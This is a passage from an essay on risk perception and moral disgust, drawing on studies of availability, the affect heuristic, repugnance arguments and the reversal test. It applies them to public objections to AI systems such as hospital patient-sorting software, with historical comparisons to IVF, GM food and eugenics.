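Lay estimates of risk can still be unreliable. People often judge how common something is by how easily they can recall or imagine a case of it, which psychologists call *availability*. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a test of this using 41 causes of death in the United States. The experimenters told students and members of the League of Women Voters that car accidents killed 50,000 people a year, then asked them to estimate the deaths from the other causes. People mostly knew which causes were common and which were rare, but they thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, and accidents about as many as disease. In fact, stroke killed 11 times as many people as homicide, and disease killed about 15 times as many as accidents.

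Two newspapers on opposite coasts each ran about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed nearly 100 times as many people. The number of deaths a newspaper reported from each cause correlated strongly with people's estimates of how many died from it, even after the researchers controlled for the true numbers (0.89 for one newspaper and 0.85 for the other). The coverage may have shaped those estimates, but editors may also print what already worries their readers.

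People also made errors when they felt sure. In a related experiment, 30% of participants gave odds of more than 50 to 1 on the false claim that homicides outnumber suicides. Estimates also depended on how the question was worded. People asked how many deaths influenza causes per 100,000 cases gave an average of 393. Others were told that 80 million people catch it in a normal year and were asked for the total number of deaths, and their answers worked out at 6 per 100,000. So lay people can rank hazards sensibly and still have very little idea of the actual numbers.

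The halo effect in the German survey may come from another shortcut, the *affect heuristic*, in which people judge both risk and benefit from a single good or bad feeling. Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested for it in 2000. Participants who read that a technology was riskier than they had thought also lowered their opinion of its benefits, though they had learned nothing about them. Good news about benefits likewise lowered participants' estimates of risk. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues replicated this in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, with two larger studies covering three technologies.

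The effect may also explain a conflict between the surveys. Fox-Glassman and Weber, who had different people rate risk and benefit, found no link between the two. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey found a very strong inverse link in individual answers, but they had the same people rate both, so one feeling could influence both ratings. A hospital brochure about shorter waiting times may therefore make a patient-sorting system seem safer without mentioning safety.

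Strong feelings can also make people less sensitive to how likely a harm is, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls *probability neglect*. In an experiment that Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee published in 2001, students said what they would pay to avoid an imaginary loss. To avoid losing $20, the typical student would pay $1 if the chance was 1% and $18 if it was 99%, close to the expected losses of $0.20 and $19.80. To avoid a painful electric shock, the typical offers were $7 and $10, an increase of less than half for a shock that was 99 times as likely. The payments were hypothetical, but if deployment decisions work the same way, a vendor who cuts the chance of a frightening failure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 may not reassure many people.

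### Nature and politics

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg thought that the psychometric method owed part of its success to averaging people's ratings. In 2000 he argued that the standard features explained only about a fifth of the differences between individuals in how risky they thought a technology was. He found that asking people whether a technology interfered with nature helped to predict how risky they thought it was, beyond what the standard features predicted. Americans who judged uses of AI by whether those uses were unnatural seem to have been responding to something similar.

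A prediction like this doesn't show why someone objects. One person worries about interfering with nature because complicated systems react in ways nobody foresaw, which is an objection about harm. Another thinks a machine should not deliver a baby at all, and calls it "risky" because the questionnaire has no better word.

Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, sought to explain the disagreement by people's politics. His theory of *cultural cognition* holds that people accept or dismiss evidence of danger according to how it fits their picture of a good society. People who value free enterprise, for example, will be slower to believe that industry is poisoning anyone than people who distrust big business. In 2009 he and his colleagues, who included Slovic, published an experiment on nanotechnology, which few Americans then knew much about. Without further information, participants who favoured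 individualism and hierarchy had similar views of the balance of risk and benefit to those who favoured equality and community. Reading the same two short, balanced paragraphs on possible risks and benefits divided the other participants. Among them, 86% of the hierarchical individualists thought that the benefits would outweigh the risks, compared with only 23% of the egalitarian communitarians.

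### Error, a wider idea of risk, or a clash of values

Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), attributes much of the gap between the public and experts to lay error. He argues that people fear what they can picture and overlook the downsides of precautions, so a government that follows them will spend money where it saves few lives. He would let citizens' considered values shape policy, but not their factual mistakes. Slovic has long argued that lay people have a richer idea of risk than experts do, including fairness, consent and catastrophe. In a 2006 review of Sunstein's book, Kahan, Slovic and others objected that much of what Sunstein calls error is people defending their way of life, and that handing such questions to experts takes a political choice away from citizens.

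Sunstein's case is strongest on questions that have a right answer. Stroke kills more people than homicide, however broadly risk is defined. But ignorance can't explain the rankings of nuclear power. The 15 experts in *Rating the Risks* rated the nine features much as the lay groups did, so they too saw nuclear power as catastrophic, involuntary and dreaded, but their risk ratings were unrelated to any of the nine features. Experts and the public agreed about what nuclear power was like but disagreed about whether those features counted as "risk", as Slovic's reading predicts.

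The public may still have misjudged the size of the danger. However much extra weight a disaster deserves, 100,000 deaths is an estimate and can be wrong, as can 3,300. How nuclear power turned out is a separate matter. The doubt about the tick-boxes for AI applies here too, since people may have called nuclear power dreaded and uncontrollable because they already thought it dangerous.

Kahan's theory best explains disagreements within the public. It would fit the difference between the Active Club's business people, who put nuclear power 8th, and the League, which Fischhoff and colleagues described as generally liberal and environmentally minded. It explains the gap between lay people and experts less well. Americans' 2013 ranking of the 30 hazards was close to the Oregon ranking of 1978 (a correlation of 0.83), although the country's politics had changed a good deal in between, and no political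 camp has formed around X-rays. On AI, majorities of both American parties say development is too fast. Opinion could still divide along party lines, and the nanotechnology experiment suggests that giving people balanced facts won't necessarily prevent this.

### Which features bear on real danger

A council can ask whether each feature would make the system more dangerous or only make people feel that it is, even if the three haven't settled this.

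Catastrophic potential affects how dangerous a technology is. If 200 hospitals sort patients with the same software, one faulty update can misdirect patients in all of them on the same night, whereas 200 tired nurses will make their mistakes separately. Even if the average number of deaths were the same, the hospitals could cope much better with the separate mistakes. The likelihood that a failure is fatal also matters, because it is a measure of severity.

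Lack of control is stronger evidence of risk when nobody can stop a failure once it has started than when only the person exposed to it lacks control. Airline passengers have no control and drivers have a great deal, yet flying is safer per mile. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants seem to have known this, because they rated cars as riskier than airliners. A board needs to find out whether a nurse can see the machine's ranking, disagree with it and overrule it in time.

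A hazard is harder to catch when its effects are delayed, because a system can harm people for years before anyone connects the injuries with it. Imposing a risk on people without asking them may be unfair, but it doesn't make a failure more likely or worse, so the council should weigh it as a question of fairness rather than as evidence about safety.

A new technology has few records to learn from, so its true failure rate could be far above or below the estimate, though newness alone doesn't make it dangerous. Slovic argued in *Perception of risk* that people learn little about trains from a train crash, while a small accident in a poorly understood system may be a sign of worse to come. People can reasonably take such an accident more seriously than its death toll alone would suggest, but they have less reason to as records build up.

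Vividness is not evidence of danger. A filmed robot accident is easier to remember than a scheduling program that quietly delays cancer appointments, but the accident may be a much smaller problem. A council also shouldn't count dread as a separate reason for concern. Dread is the reaction the council is trying to evaluate, and the prospect of catastrophe and loss of control may have caused it, so counting all three would count the same thing twice.

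### What people notice and miss about generative AI

The classic studies mostly covered old hazards. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 Americans scenarios about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. They wrote 24 scenarios, two for each of 12 ways generative AI can fail, and based many on reported incidents. Eight specialists in responsible AI checked them, four to each scenario. For 21 of the 24, at least three of the four specialists agreed that the scenario showed the intended failure. The researchers settled the other three by discussion and moved two to a different type of failure.

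Each participant saw one scenario. Half read only about the use, such as asking Waso for recipes for a friend with a nut allergy, and said what might go wrong. The other half also read what did go wrong (Waso suggests a recipe with a cereal that contains nuts) and said how likely something like that was in real life.

People were good at foreseeing faults that a user can see on the screen. Of the answers about what might go wrong, 27.8% mentioned poor output and 26.7% mentioned *hallucination*, when a system makes up false information. People also predicted harms that suited the setting. Those who knew only about the nut allergy tended to name bodily injury, as did those who had read about the cereal.

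They rarely mentioned developers' failure to explain what a system can't do, problems with how developers collect and use data, or malicious use, though the last two are common in reported incidents. An older experiment in *Facts vs. Fears* suggests why. Students saw a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, with a final branch for "all other problems". When the experimenters removed branches that accounted for about 39% of failures, the students should have raised their estimate for "other" from roughly 8% to 47%, but they only doubled it. People underestimate causes they aren't shown, and a chatbot's user never sees its training data.

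Part of the gap may come from the study's design. Most scenarios cast the participant as the user, and few people imagine themselves doing harm. About 93% of participants also used generative AI, and the researchers do not claim that the sample is nationally representative. The few non-users brought up data collection more often, and one called the technology "built on the theft of intellectual properties and plagiarism." Li and colleagues suggest that this concern may be one reason some people refuse to use generative AI. If so, a council that consults only a system's users could miss the residents most alert to the problem.

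The study can't show whether people judge the probability of AI failures well, because the specialists agreed only on what kind of failure each scenario contained, not on how often it happens. Participants thought most of the failures were likely, whereas people in an earlier survey that asked about AI risks in the abstract had rated most of those risks unlikely. Li and colleagues suspect the stories made the difference, and availability would produce that effect. A council that illustrates its questionnaire with a realistic mishap should expect higher estimates of risk than one that asks about the same system in general terms.

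## Whether moral revulsion is evidence of harm or wrong

Some people who object to a use of AI would still object if it were perfectly safe, and a few of them can't say why. A hospital board could treat that reaction as a fact about its patients that it has to respect or work around, or as evidence that something is wrong with the AI system. In 1997, a few months after scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, the American bioethicist Leon Kass argued in an essay against human cloning that revulsion can be evidence of this kind. He expanded the essay as *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1998).

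### The argument from repugnance

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. The idea of cloning a human being repels people of very different kinds, including believers, atheists and scientists.
2. Revulsion is not an argument, and people now calmly accept some things that used to repel them.
3. In "crucial cases", however, revulsion expresses a wisdom that reason can't fully put into words. Nobody can give an argument equal to the horror of cannibalism or of incest between father and daughter, and nobody thinks the horror suspect on that account.
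4. Cloning is one of these cases. It repels people because it violates things they rightly hold dear, and its strangeness has nothing to do with it.
5. Widespread revulsion at cloning is therefore *prima facie* evidence of a violation, meaning evidence that stands until somebody rebuts it. Anyone who puts the revulsion down to timidity or superstition has to prove it.

Kass's argument from repugnance is about wrong, and he keeps it separate from his arguments about harm. He is suspicious of people who explain the horror of incest by the genetic risks of inbreeding, because he thinks they leave out most of what is wrong with it. His objection to cloning on grounds of harm is that the first attempts would be dangerous experiments on a child who had no say. The scientists who cloned Dolly had transferred 277 nuclei to get one live lamb. A better success rate would weaken that objection but not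 the argument from repugnance. A board can't use the argument from repugnance to show that a patient-sorting system will send people to the wrong queue.

The third step is weaker than it looks. Kass's list also includes rape and murder, and people can give excellent arguments against both, starting with what happens to the victim, though none as strong as the feeling. So these examples show that revulsion can go beyond the available reasons, but they don't show that it needs no reasons at all. Mutilating a corpse is a better example for him because a corpse can't suffer.

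The bigger problem is how to recognise a crucial case. McConnell and Kennett (2016), in *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance*, point out that Kass lets reason overrule revulsion in surgery, where cutting into a body is repellent but may save it. Kass has also disapproved of licking ice cream in public. In 1912 Viscount Helmsley told the British House of Commons that the militant campaign for women's votes was close to "nauseating", and presumably he too thought he was reacting to more than novelty. If the feeling is the same in all these cases, it takes a reason to tell the wise revulsions from the foolish ones, and Kass then has to argue for his view.

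### Feelings with thoughts behind them

The British philosopher Mary Midgley defended what she called the "yuk factor" on more modest grounds. In *The Myths We Live By* (2003), she argued that feelings contain thoughts, often ones that people haven't yet worked out, so the sensible response to disgust is to find the thought and examine it. In an earlier article, *Biotechnology and Monstrosity* (2000), she accepted that people might dismiss the objection, as long as they looked at it first.

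Midgley's best example is mad cow disease, which spread in Britain after the industry put sheep's brains and other animal waste into cattle feed. Many people said the industry had got what it asked for, though they didn't claim to have known that the feed would cause this disease. On Midgley's reconstruction, they thought that it is wrong to treat cows without any regard for what sort of animal they are, and that people who are that careless should expect trouble, even if no one can say what kind. Disgust at the feed would then be direct evidence that the practice was wrong and indirect evidence that it would cause harm.

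Something similar could hold for AI. Suppose a company has a chatbot impersonate a widow's dead husband, and the chatbot begs her not to cancel the subscription. People are revolted because the company is exploiting her grief. A company willing to do that may well be careless with her data too, so the board has reason to investigate. But this inference from wrong to harm depends on the wrong being a kind of carelessness or greed, so it doesn't work when somebody merely finds the synthetic voice creepy. The cattle example also relies a good deal on hindsight, because nobody kept a list of the farming practices that disgusted people but did no damage.

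Disgust can also alert people to a wrong before they have worked out the arguments against it. In the sixteenth century, when most Europeans took judicial torture for granted, Montaigne and a few others called it monstrous, and Midgley says the strength of their feeling made other people listen. She knew that disgust can also come from unfamiliarity or a chance association, like a horror of cats. Gonzalez-Arnal objects to Midgley's own use of disgust in *Are chimeras ‘natural’?*, arguing that current evolutionary theory does not make mixtures of species unnatural, so the "yuk" they provoke should carry no moral weight. Midgley hoped for this kind of dispute, in which one person spells out the thought behind the feeling and another tests it.

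Sabine Roeser, a Dutch philosopher of technology, defends emotions about risk more generally. She argues that sympathy and indignation help people notice the injustice and lack of consent that a calculation of expected harm leaves out. A patient-sorting system might, for example, reduce deaths overall but make more mistakes with patients who speak little English. If a nurse is angry on those patients' behalf, her anger is evidence of wrong because it picks out an unfair distribution that the total number of deaths doesn't show. It also suggests that the board could measure error rates by language.

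Roeser's argument is convincing for indignation and sympathy, which are about somebody and what happened to them. It doesn't carry over automatically to disgust.

### Outcast groups and old poisons

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks the difference between anger and disgust is important because an angry person believes that someone has done wrong, and other people can check that belief. Disgust, she argues in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), is about contamination, and majorities have repeatedly turned it on people they wanted to keep down, including Jews, women, gay men and the lowest Hindu castes. In *Disgust as Heuristic*, Fischer quotes her verdict that it is "problematic and irrational" to use disgust as a guide to wrongness.

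Defenders of disgust reply that this argument would rule out every emotion. People have also committed atrocities out of anger and love for their country, yet few philosophers conclude that anger is never informative. The reply is fair, but Nussbaum's warning is still useful, because disgust at an act easily becomes disgust at the people who do it. Disgust at romances with robots, for instance, could easily become contempt for the lonely people who use them. A board can ask objectors whether they would feel the same if they admired the users, and if they say no, their reaction is mostly about the users.

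Another philosopher, Daniel Kelly, concludes from the origins of disgust that repugnance has no bearing on moral justification. In *Yuck!* (2011) he argues that disgust evolved to stop people from swallowing poison and catching infections. An oversensitive reaction is useful for that purpose, since refusing a good meal does little harm and eating a bad one can kill. People then came to apply the same oversensitive reaction to strangers and rule-breakers, who usually pose no risk of infection. On Kelly's account, disgust should therefore produce many *false alarms*, which are strong reactions to things that prove harmless.

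Disgust's evolutionary origin doesn't show that it is unreliable about social matters. The brain didn't evolve for reading either, and people read perfectly well. Fischer reports a version of this reply, that all the emotions have evolutionary histories that fit their present moral uses badly. But the reply shows only that disgust could be reliable about social matters, and its defenders still have to show that it is. The harm from a false alarm also depends on how people act on it. Oversensitivity may be tolerable if a board responds to public disgust by delaying a system for a month while someone checks it, but a mistaken ban could harm patients for years.

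### Whether disgust produces the judgement

All these arguments assume that disgust comes before the moral judgement. May (2016), in *Repugnance as Performance Error*, explains that if people feel disgusted by cloning because they already think it wrong, their disgust is evidence of what they believe but gives no further reason to think they are right.

Psychologists have tested whether disgust can lead to moral condemnation by disgusting people with something irrelevant and then asking them for moral judgements. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) describes the main experiments. Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust at an ordinary word, "take" or "often", and put the word in some of the stories they were asked to judge. Simone Schnall and her colleagues used fart spray, a filthy desk, and a film scene in which a man searches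 a revolting public toilet for his drugs. In each case, disgusted participants condemned misdeeds more harshly, although with the desk and the film this was true only of people who pay a lot of attention to their own bodily sensations.

May accepts most of these results but denies that they matter much. In one comparison from the hypnosis study, the average rating of wrongness was 2.7 out of 100 in one group and 14 in the other, so both groups thought the act was roughly acceptable. He compares disgust to tiredness or bad print. In an unrelated experiment, people accepted an average of 8.36 statements such as "Lima is in Peru" when the text was easy to read and 8.09 when it was faint, but nobody would count legible type as part of how people know geography. May calls such effects *performance errors*, meaning slips that come from temporary conditions and don't reflect what a person understands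 about the subject. By contrast, whether someone meant to do harm can move judgements from one end of the scale to the other.

Landy and Goodwin then pooled 50 experiments, many of them unpublished. They expressed each result as *d*, the gap between the disgusted group and the control group in standard deviations. The average was 0.11, which means that disgust explained about 0.3% of the variation in people's judgements. Published studies averaged 0.17 and unpublished ones 0.03, which suggests that experiments that found no effect tended to go unpublished.

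To correct for this, they used a method based on the scatter of small studies. Small studies are imprecise, so about as many should undershoot the true effect as overshoot it. If the undershooting ones are missing, the analyst adds invented studies that mirror the overshooting ones and recalculates the average. Adding ten such studies to the published ones gave an effect of −0.01. The correction is partly guesswork, but there is another reason to treat even 0.11 as an upper limit. Someone filling in forms at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter, and the annoyance could be what makes the judgements harsher.

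Disgusting tastes and smells had larger effects in this analysis. The most striking result came from an experiment in which 57 people drank something bitter, sweet or neutral. In *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment*, several laboratories repeated this experiment with more than 1,100 people and found no reliable difference. Landy and Goodwin also found that disgust made innocent acts seem slightly wrong (*d* = 0.21), but only 13 studies had tested this, and the unpublished ones showed no clear effect.

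People who are more easily disgusted tend to make stricter moral judgments. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2023) found a correlation of 0.23 across 72,443 people. The correlation doesn't show which causes the other. Strict people may notice more things to be disgusted by, such as dog mess that a neighbour should have picked up, and conservative politics may be associated with both.

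The failure of the experiments does little damage to Kass's argument, because he was writing about disgust at the thing itself, and the experiments tested disgust from unrelated sources, such as a bad smell. The failure even helps him in one way, because it much weakens an argument against him. If a dirty desk could shift people's moral revulsion, that revulsion would be poor evidence of harm or wrong. McConnell and Kennett used the early experiments against Kass in this way, though they warned that the results needed caution.

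He can no longer rely on the best experimental evidence that disgust influences moral judgement at all, and the few studies of disgust at the act itself don't replace it. In a 2011 experiment by Edward Royzman and colleagues, participants read about dilemmas in which only incest could prevent a serious harm. Their verdicts depended mainly on which choice they thought would do less harm, and much less on how disgusted they were. In *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm*, people read about someone who goes to a crowded festival while ill. Describing the behaviour as harmful accounted for about a third of the variation in how far readers moralized it, while describing it as disgusting accounted for almost none. The study covered only one behaviour and about 200 readers, so it would be rash to generalise from it to robot companions.

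May leaves room for a different defence of Kass. He agrees that people can be justified in a moral belief that they can't explain, just as English speakers can tell that a nonsensical sentence is grammatical without knowing the rule. On this view, the quick judgement that a use of AI is wrong may still count for something, and the queasiness that comes with it adds little. A council should therefore not treat "it makes me sick" as stronger evidence of wrong than a calm "I think it's wrong". (It may be a sign of a heavier burden on the person who has to live with the system, which matters for preference objections.)

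### A rule of thumb and its record

Fischer defends a more modest role for disgust. He thinks it triggers a rule of thumb that, roughly, if something is disgusting and people like us wouldn't do it, then it is wrong. The rule detects breaches of a community's norms, but whether a breach is wrong depends on whether there are good reasons for the norm. He therefore thinks people should trust their disgust in areas where they have usually found such reasons.

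In Fischer's example, a man called Steve is disgusted by gay sex, looks for a good argument that it is wrong and can't find one. The same happens with open relationships and several other sexual practices. After enough failures, he should stop trusting his disgust about sex, even about practices he has never considered. But Steve is also disgusted by dogfighting and factory farms, and in these cases he always finds good arguments that they are wrong. So when slaughter on a humane family farm disgusts him, he may trust the feeling for a while, even though he has no argument yet.

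Applying this to AI takes some care because "new technology" is a very broad area in which to keep a record, and most uses of AI are too recent to have established customs. It is more useful to ask which older norm the system seems to break. The chatbot that impersonates the widow's husband breaks a norm against deceiving grieving people for money, and there are very strong reasons for that norm. An AI portrait in a council building would have to break something like "pictures should come from people", which needs much more defending.

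The rule also favours existing practices. When Montaigne condemned torture, his community practised it, so "we wouldn't do that" was false and his disgust would have carried no weight under the rule. The first person to see that an accepted practice is wrong will always fail this test, and a board that relied on it alone would miss objections to forms of automation that everyone is already used to.

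In *How Wise Is Repugnance?*, the economist Bryan Caplan suggests discounting disgust when its object is unfamiliar, when it involves bodily fluids or the insides of bodies, when other people encourage the reaction, or when people quickly get used to it, as they did to in vitro fertilisation. Unfamiliarity and encouragement are common with AI, where unsettling clips often reach people with captions that encourage disgust. Getting used to something is a weaker reason to discount disgust, because soldiers have got used to atrocities. These circumstances make disgust likely whether or not anything is wrong, so it is weaker evidence for the board when they are present, though they don't prove a system harmless or right.

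### What an intuition has to learn from

People can't tell from how an intuition feels whether it is a good one. McConnell and Kennett borrow the case of Emily, a student who leaves a chemistry doctorate because of a restlessness she considers irrational, and later realises that the programme never suited her. In their altered version, she has absorbed the idea that science is not for women, and she comes to regret leaving. She feels exactly the same when she quits in both versions, but the feeling has a different source in each.

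The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman spent their careers on opposite sides of the debate over whether to trust intuition. Klein admired the intuitions of fire commanders, who can sense that a floor is about to collapse, while Kahneman had studied confident professionals whose predictions were little better than chance. In a joint 2009 paper, they concluded that an intuition deserves trust if the person formed it in a regular environment, where the same signs tend to precede the same results, and had plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses who look after premature babies meet both conditions, but people who pick shares don't. A person's confidence in an intuition doesn't help show whether it is trustworthy.

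These conditions work well for judging whether an intuition is evidence of harm. A nurse who has sorted emergency patients for twenty years has often learned within hours whether she was right. If she says the machine has put a particular man too far down the list, the board should take this seriously even if she can't explain it. Her hunch about how often the machine will fail across the country deserves much less weight, because she has had no practice at predicting that. The hunch of a resident who has only read about the system deserves even less.

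It is harder to tell whether revulsion is evidence of wrong, because moral judgments can't be checked against visible outcomes. People can see a patient get worse after being placed too low on a waiting list, but no visible event shows whether it is wrong to let a machine decide who waits. The closest thing to feedback is other people's reactions, and everyone has had years of those in response to lying, favouritism and broken promises. But people only learn from complaints they hear and take seriously. Slave owners, for example, failed to learn that slavery was wrong even though many people around them could have told them.

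Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher at Harvard, compares moral thinking to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are gut reactions, which are quick and work well in ordinary situations. In a 2014 paper he argued that they are least reliable on problems that neither evolution, culture nor personal experience has prepared people for, since it would be a kind of miracle if they happened to be right about those. McConnell and Kennett take a similar view of repugnance at new technologies. They think it can alert people to the need for caution but should not end the discussion.

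In an article published the same year, the philosopher Peter Railton challenged this low opinion of intuition in general. He argues that the emotional system is always learning and uses what it has learned to anticipate how new situations will turn out, as an experienced driver does on an unfamiliar road. Someone who condemns the brother and sister in Haidt's story may have learned that sex between siblings tends to wreck families. In the story no harm followed, but the siblings still took a reckless risk, and the reader's intuition may be a response to that risk.

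Most uses of AI are only partly new. A companion app that flatters a lonely man so that he will pay for upgrades does what people have long done to each other, and intuitions about false friends draw on that experience. But nobody has comparable experience of one program that befriends ten million people and changes its personality overnight. People therefore have better grounds to trust their intuitions about some of the wrongs in AI, such as deceit and exploitation, than their intuitions about the size of the harms, which should be estimated from tests and records.

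### The reversal test

People may also dislike a change simply because they prefer whatever arrangement already exists, a tendency called *status quo bias*. In 2006 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect it. If someone thinks that raising some quantity would have bad consequences overall, and that lowering it would too, they are claiming that the present level is the best available, or close to it. That would be quite a coincidence, so they should explain it. If they can't, status quo bias is a likely explanation.

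In patient sorting, for example, many hospitals already have nurses score a patient's pulse, breathing and temperature on a chart and add up the points, so a formula already helps to decide who goes first. The AI system would increase the formula's share of the decision, and some residents find that repellent. If the board asked them whether it should scrap the chart and rely on the nurses' judgement alone, most would probably say no. They would then need to explain why the present mixture is right.

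They may have good answers. One is that a nurse can check the sum on a chart in seconds but can't check the program. This is an objection about harm, and the board could respond by requiring the program to list what moved each patient up or down. The staff may also have adjusted the present mixture over many years until it worked. Or the changeover might cause mistakes, which would be a reason to introduce the system one ward at a time. Someone without such an answer may still be right, but the board has less reason to treat their reaction as evidence of harm.

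Bostrom and Ord also devised a *double reversal test*, which removes the advantage of familiarity. Suppose a flu epidemic keeps half the nurses at home and sorting becomes less accurate. The hospital installs the program, and accuracy returns to its old level. When the nurses recover, keeping the program would make accuracy higher than it ever was. Should the hospital switch the program off to return to the old level? A person who opposed the program before the epidemic but would now keep it seems to have preferred the old level because it was familiar. The comparison is fair only if the board gives the same accuracy figures both times. Otherwise the person may have changed their mind because the epidemic showed that the program works, which is a good reason.

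Both tests concern consequences, so they are better at exposing weak objections based on harm than weak objections based on principle. A resident who believes that a human must decide who waits can consistently say that the hospital should switch the program off when the nurses return. Habit doesn't explain that view, but it could be consistent and still be wrong.

The choice of scale can also be awkward. A hospital with no robots delivering babies can't reduce their number, so a board that wants to apply the test there has to pick a broader quantity, such as how much machines do in the delivery room, which is already above zero because monitors sound alarms. A resident who objects to the robots may also reject that scale, saying that a paper chart and a learning program don't belong on it together because the nurse uses the chart, whereas the program makes the decision. The board can look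 into that by finding out how often nurses overrule the program on a busy night.

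## How often past alarm proved right

A board unsure whether its patients' revulsion is evidence of anything could look at how similar reactions turned out in the past, but its conclusion would depend on who chose the example. Someone who wants the board to ignore the public will cite in vitro fertilisation (IVF), while someone who wants it to listen will cite eugenics. In IVF, doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb.

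### Four possible outcomes

A fair record has to cover four outcomes. People may react strongly to something that proves harmful (a *hit*) or harmless (a *false alarm*), or they may not react strongly to something that proves harmful (a *miss*) or harmless.

| | Proved harmful | Proved mostly harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong reaction** | *Hits:* mad cow disease; eugenic sterilisation (a minority objected); nuclear power (major accidents, waste) | *False alarms:* IVF; genetically modified (GM) food; nuclear power (total deaths) |
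| **Little or no reaction** | *Misses:* asbestos; leaded petrol; eugenic sterilisation (most people approved) | Ballpoint pens, zips and thousands of other things |

Historians almost never write about harmless technologies that the public accepted calmly, such as the ballpoint pen, although these must be by far the most common case. Leaving them out distorts the record. To use invented figures, suppose that 20 out of 1,000 new technologies are harmful, and that 10 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones revolt the public. A historian who looks only at the technologies that caused revulsion will find that half of them were harmless, and may conclude that revulsion is no better than a coin toss. But the public was revolted by half of the harmful technologies and only about 1% of the harmless ones, so its revulsion was very informative.

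### IVF

People's greatest fear about IVF was that handling eggs and embryos in a laboratory would produce damaged children. Doctors carried out more than 60 tests on Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, in the days after her birth in England in July 1978, according to *A Baby Named Louise*. Her parents' deal with a newspaper group promised the full fee only if she had no serious abnormality. She was healthy, and more than a million IVF babies were born over the next 25 years, according to Kiefer's *Gallup Brain*. IVF has caused medical problems, notably premature births when doctors transferred several embryos at once and women had twins or triplets. But it did not produce the large numbers of damaged children people had feared, so the alarm about harm was false.

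Accounts differ on how alarmed the public was about IVF. Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee* presents it as a typical case of revulsion giving way to approval. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans thought that producing test-tube babies was "against God's will", but soon after Brown's birth a Gallup poll found 60% in favour. The Center for Genetics and Society says people responded to IVF with fascination and approval from the start, and it accuses those who say otherwise of rewriting history to suggest that the public will also get used to cloning and "designer babies".

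The two polls can't settle this because their questions covered different things. Weber, in *Pandora's Baby*, a review of Robin Marantz Henig's history of IVF, quotes a description of the 1969 poll that lumps IVF together with artificial insemination and surrogate motherhood. The 1978 wording is in the appendix to the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979). Gallup described a married couple who could not otherwise have a child, and asked people to choose between opposing the operation as "not natural" and favouring it because it would give such couples a child. 60% were in favour and 27% against (a later Gallup article gives 28%). The Center seems to be right about 1978, but nobody knows how people would have answered the same question in 1969.

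A Harris survey of 1,501 American women in the same week shows more clearly why people objected. It found that 52% approved of the procedure and 24% disapproved, but 63% would have prohibited it until further testing showed whether it caused birth defects. Only 5% said that it should never be available. Most of the reluctance was therefore about harm, a concern that the birth of healthy babies could resolve. But safety can't explain why 85% would have let married couples use IVF if they had no other way to have children, while only 21% said the same of unmarried couples living together.

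IVF is a poor example of calm experts overcoming a frightened public, because some of the strongest hostility came from specialists. In Britain, the Medical Research Council, the British Medical Association and the Royal Society had "almost visceral reactions" against it before 1978, according to *Robert Edwards*, a history of the scientist who helped develop IVF. The press took a "straightforwardly celebratory approach" to Brown's birth, according to *‘Now She’s Just an Ordinary Baby’*. American experts came round quickly. Christianity Today's *HEW Ethics Advisory Board* (1979) reported that a government panel of doctors, scientists and ethicists had found IVF research ethically acceptable less than a year after the birth.

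The objection to discarding embryos has persisted despite the safety data on IVF, because it doesn't depend on whether the procedure is safe. In the 1978 Harris survey, 40% of the women opposed letting doctors fertilise several eggs and throw away the spares. In AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024), 62% of Americans favoured protecting access to IVF, but a quarter wanted to make it illegal to destroy embryos created in the process. The same year, Gallup found that most people in the South supported legal protection for embryos, while majorities in every other region opposed it.

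Australian polls suggest that concern about discarded embryos can affect support for IVF itself. Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues (2003), in *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*, found that approval was 77% in 1981 and fell eight points the next year, perhaps because of publicity about discarded embryos, before reaching 86% in 2001. The birth of a million healthy children through IVF proves the fears about birth defects wrong, but it is not evidence about whether an embryo has a right to life.

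### Genetically modified food

GM food met with more opposition than IVF did, as the 2016 survey by Scott, Inbar and Rozin showed. That year, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed about 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on sale were riskier to eat than ordinary ones. The committee also compared long-term health records from North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those from western Europe, where people had eaten very little of it. It found no difference in disease that it could attribute to GM food.

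The alarm about eating GM food looks false. The committee was less reassuring about farming, where heavy use of one weedkiller on crops engineered to survive it had produced resistant weeds. Whether the alarm about GM crops was false overall depends on which fear one checks. Someone who thinks it wrong to move genes between species has made no prediction about health or weeds, so the 900 studies give them no reason to change their mind.

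### Eugenic sterilisation

In 1907 Indiana passed the first law that let a state sterilise people against their will because officials judged them unfit to have children. More than thirty other states passed similar laws, and together they sterilised over 60,000 people. Many leading biologists and doctors approved, and the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one in 1927. The Catholic Church condemned such laws in 1930. Poverty and low test scores aren't inherited in the simple way that eugenicists supposed, and forced surgery would have been unjustified even if they were.

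In Britain the early fight was over detention. The writer G. K. Chesterton and the MP Josiah Wedgwood campaigned against a bill to lock up people whom doctors classed as mentally deficient (Catholic Herald, 2026). Wedgwood complained that it would leave people "handed over to the specialists" with no right to take them to court. The government withdrew the bill, although the Commons had backed it by 230 to 38. Parliament then passed an amended version in 1913, and tens of thousands of people lost their freedom.

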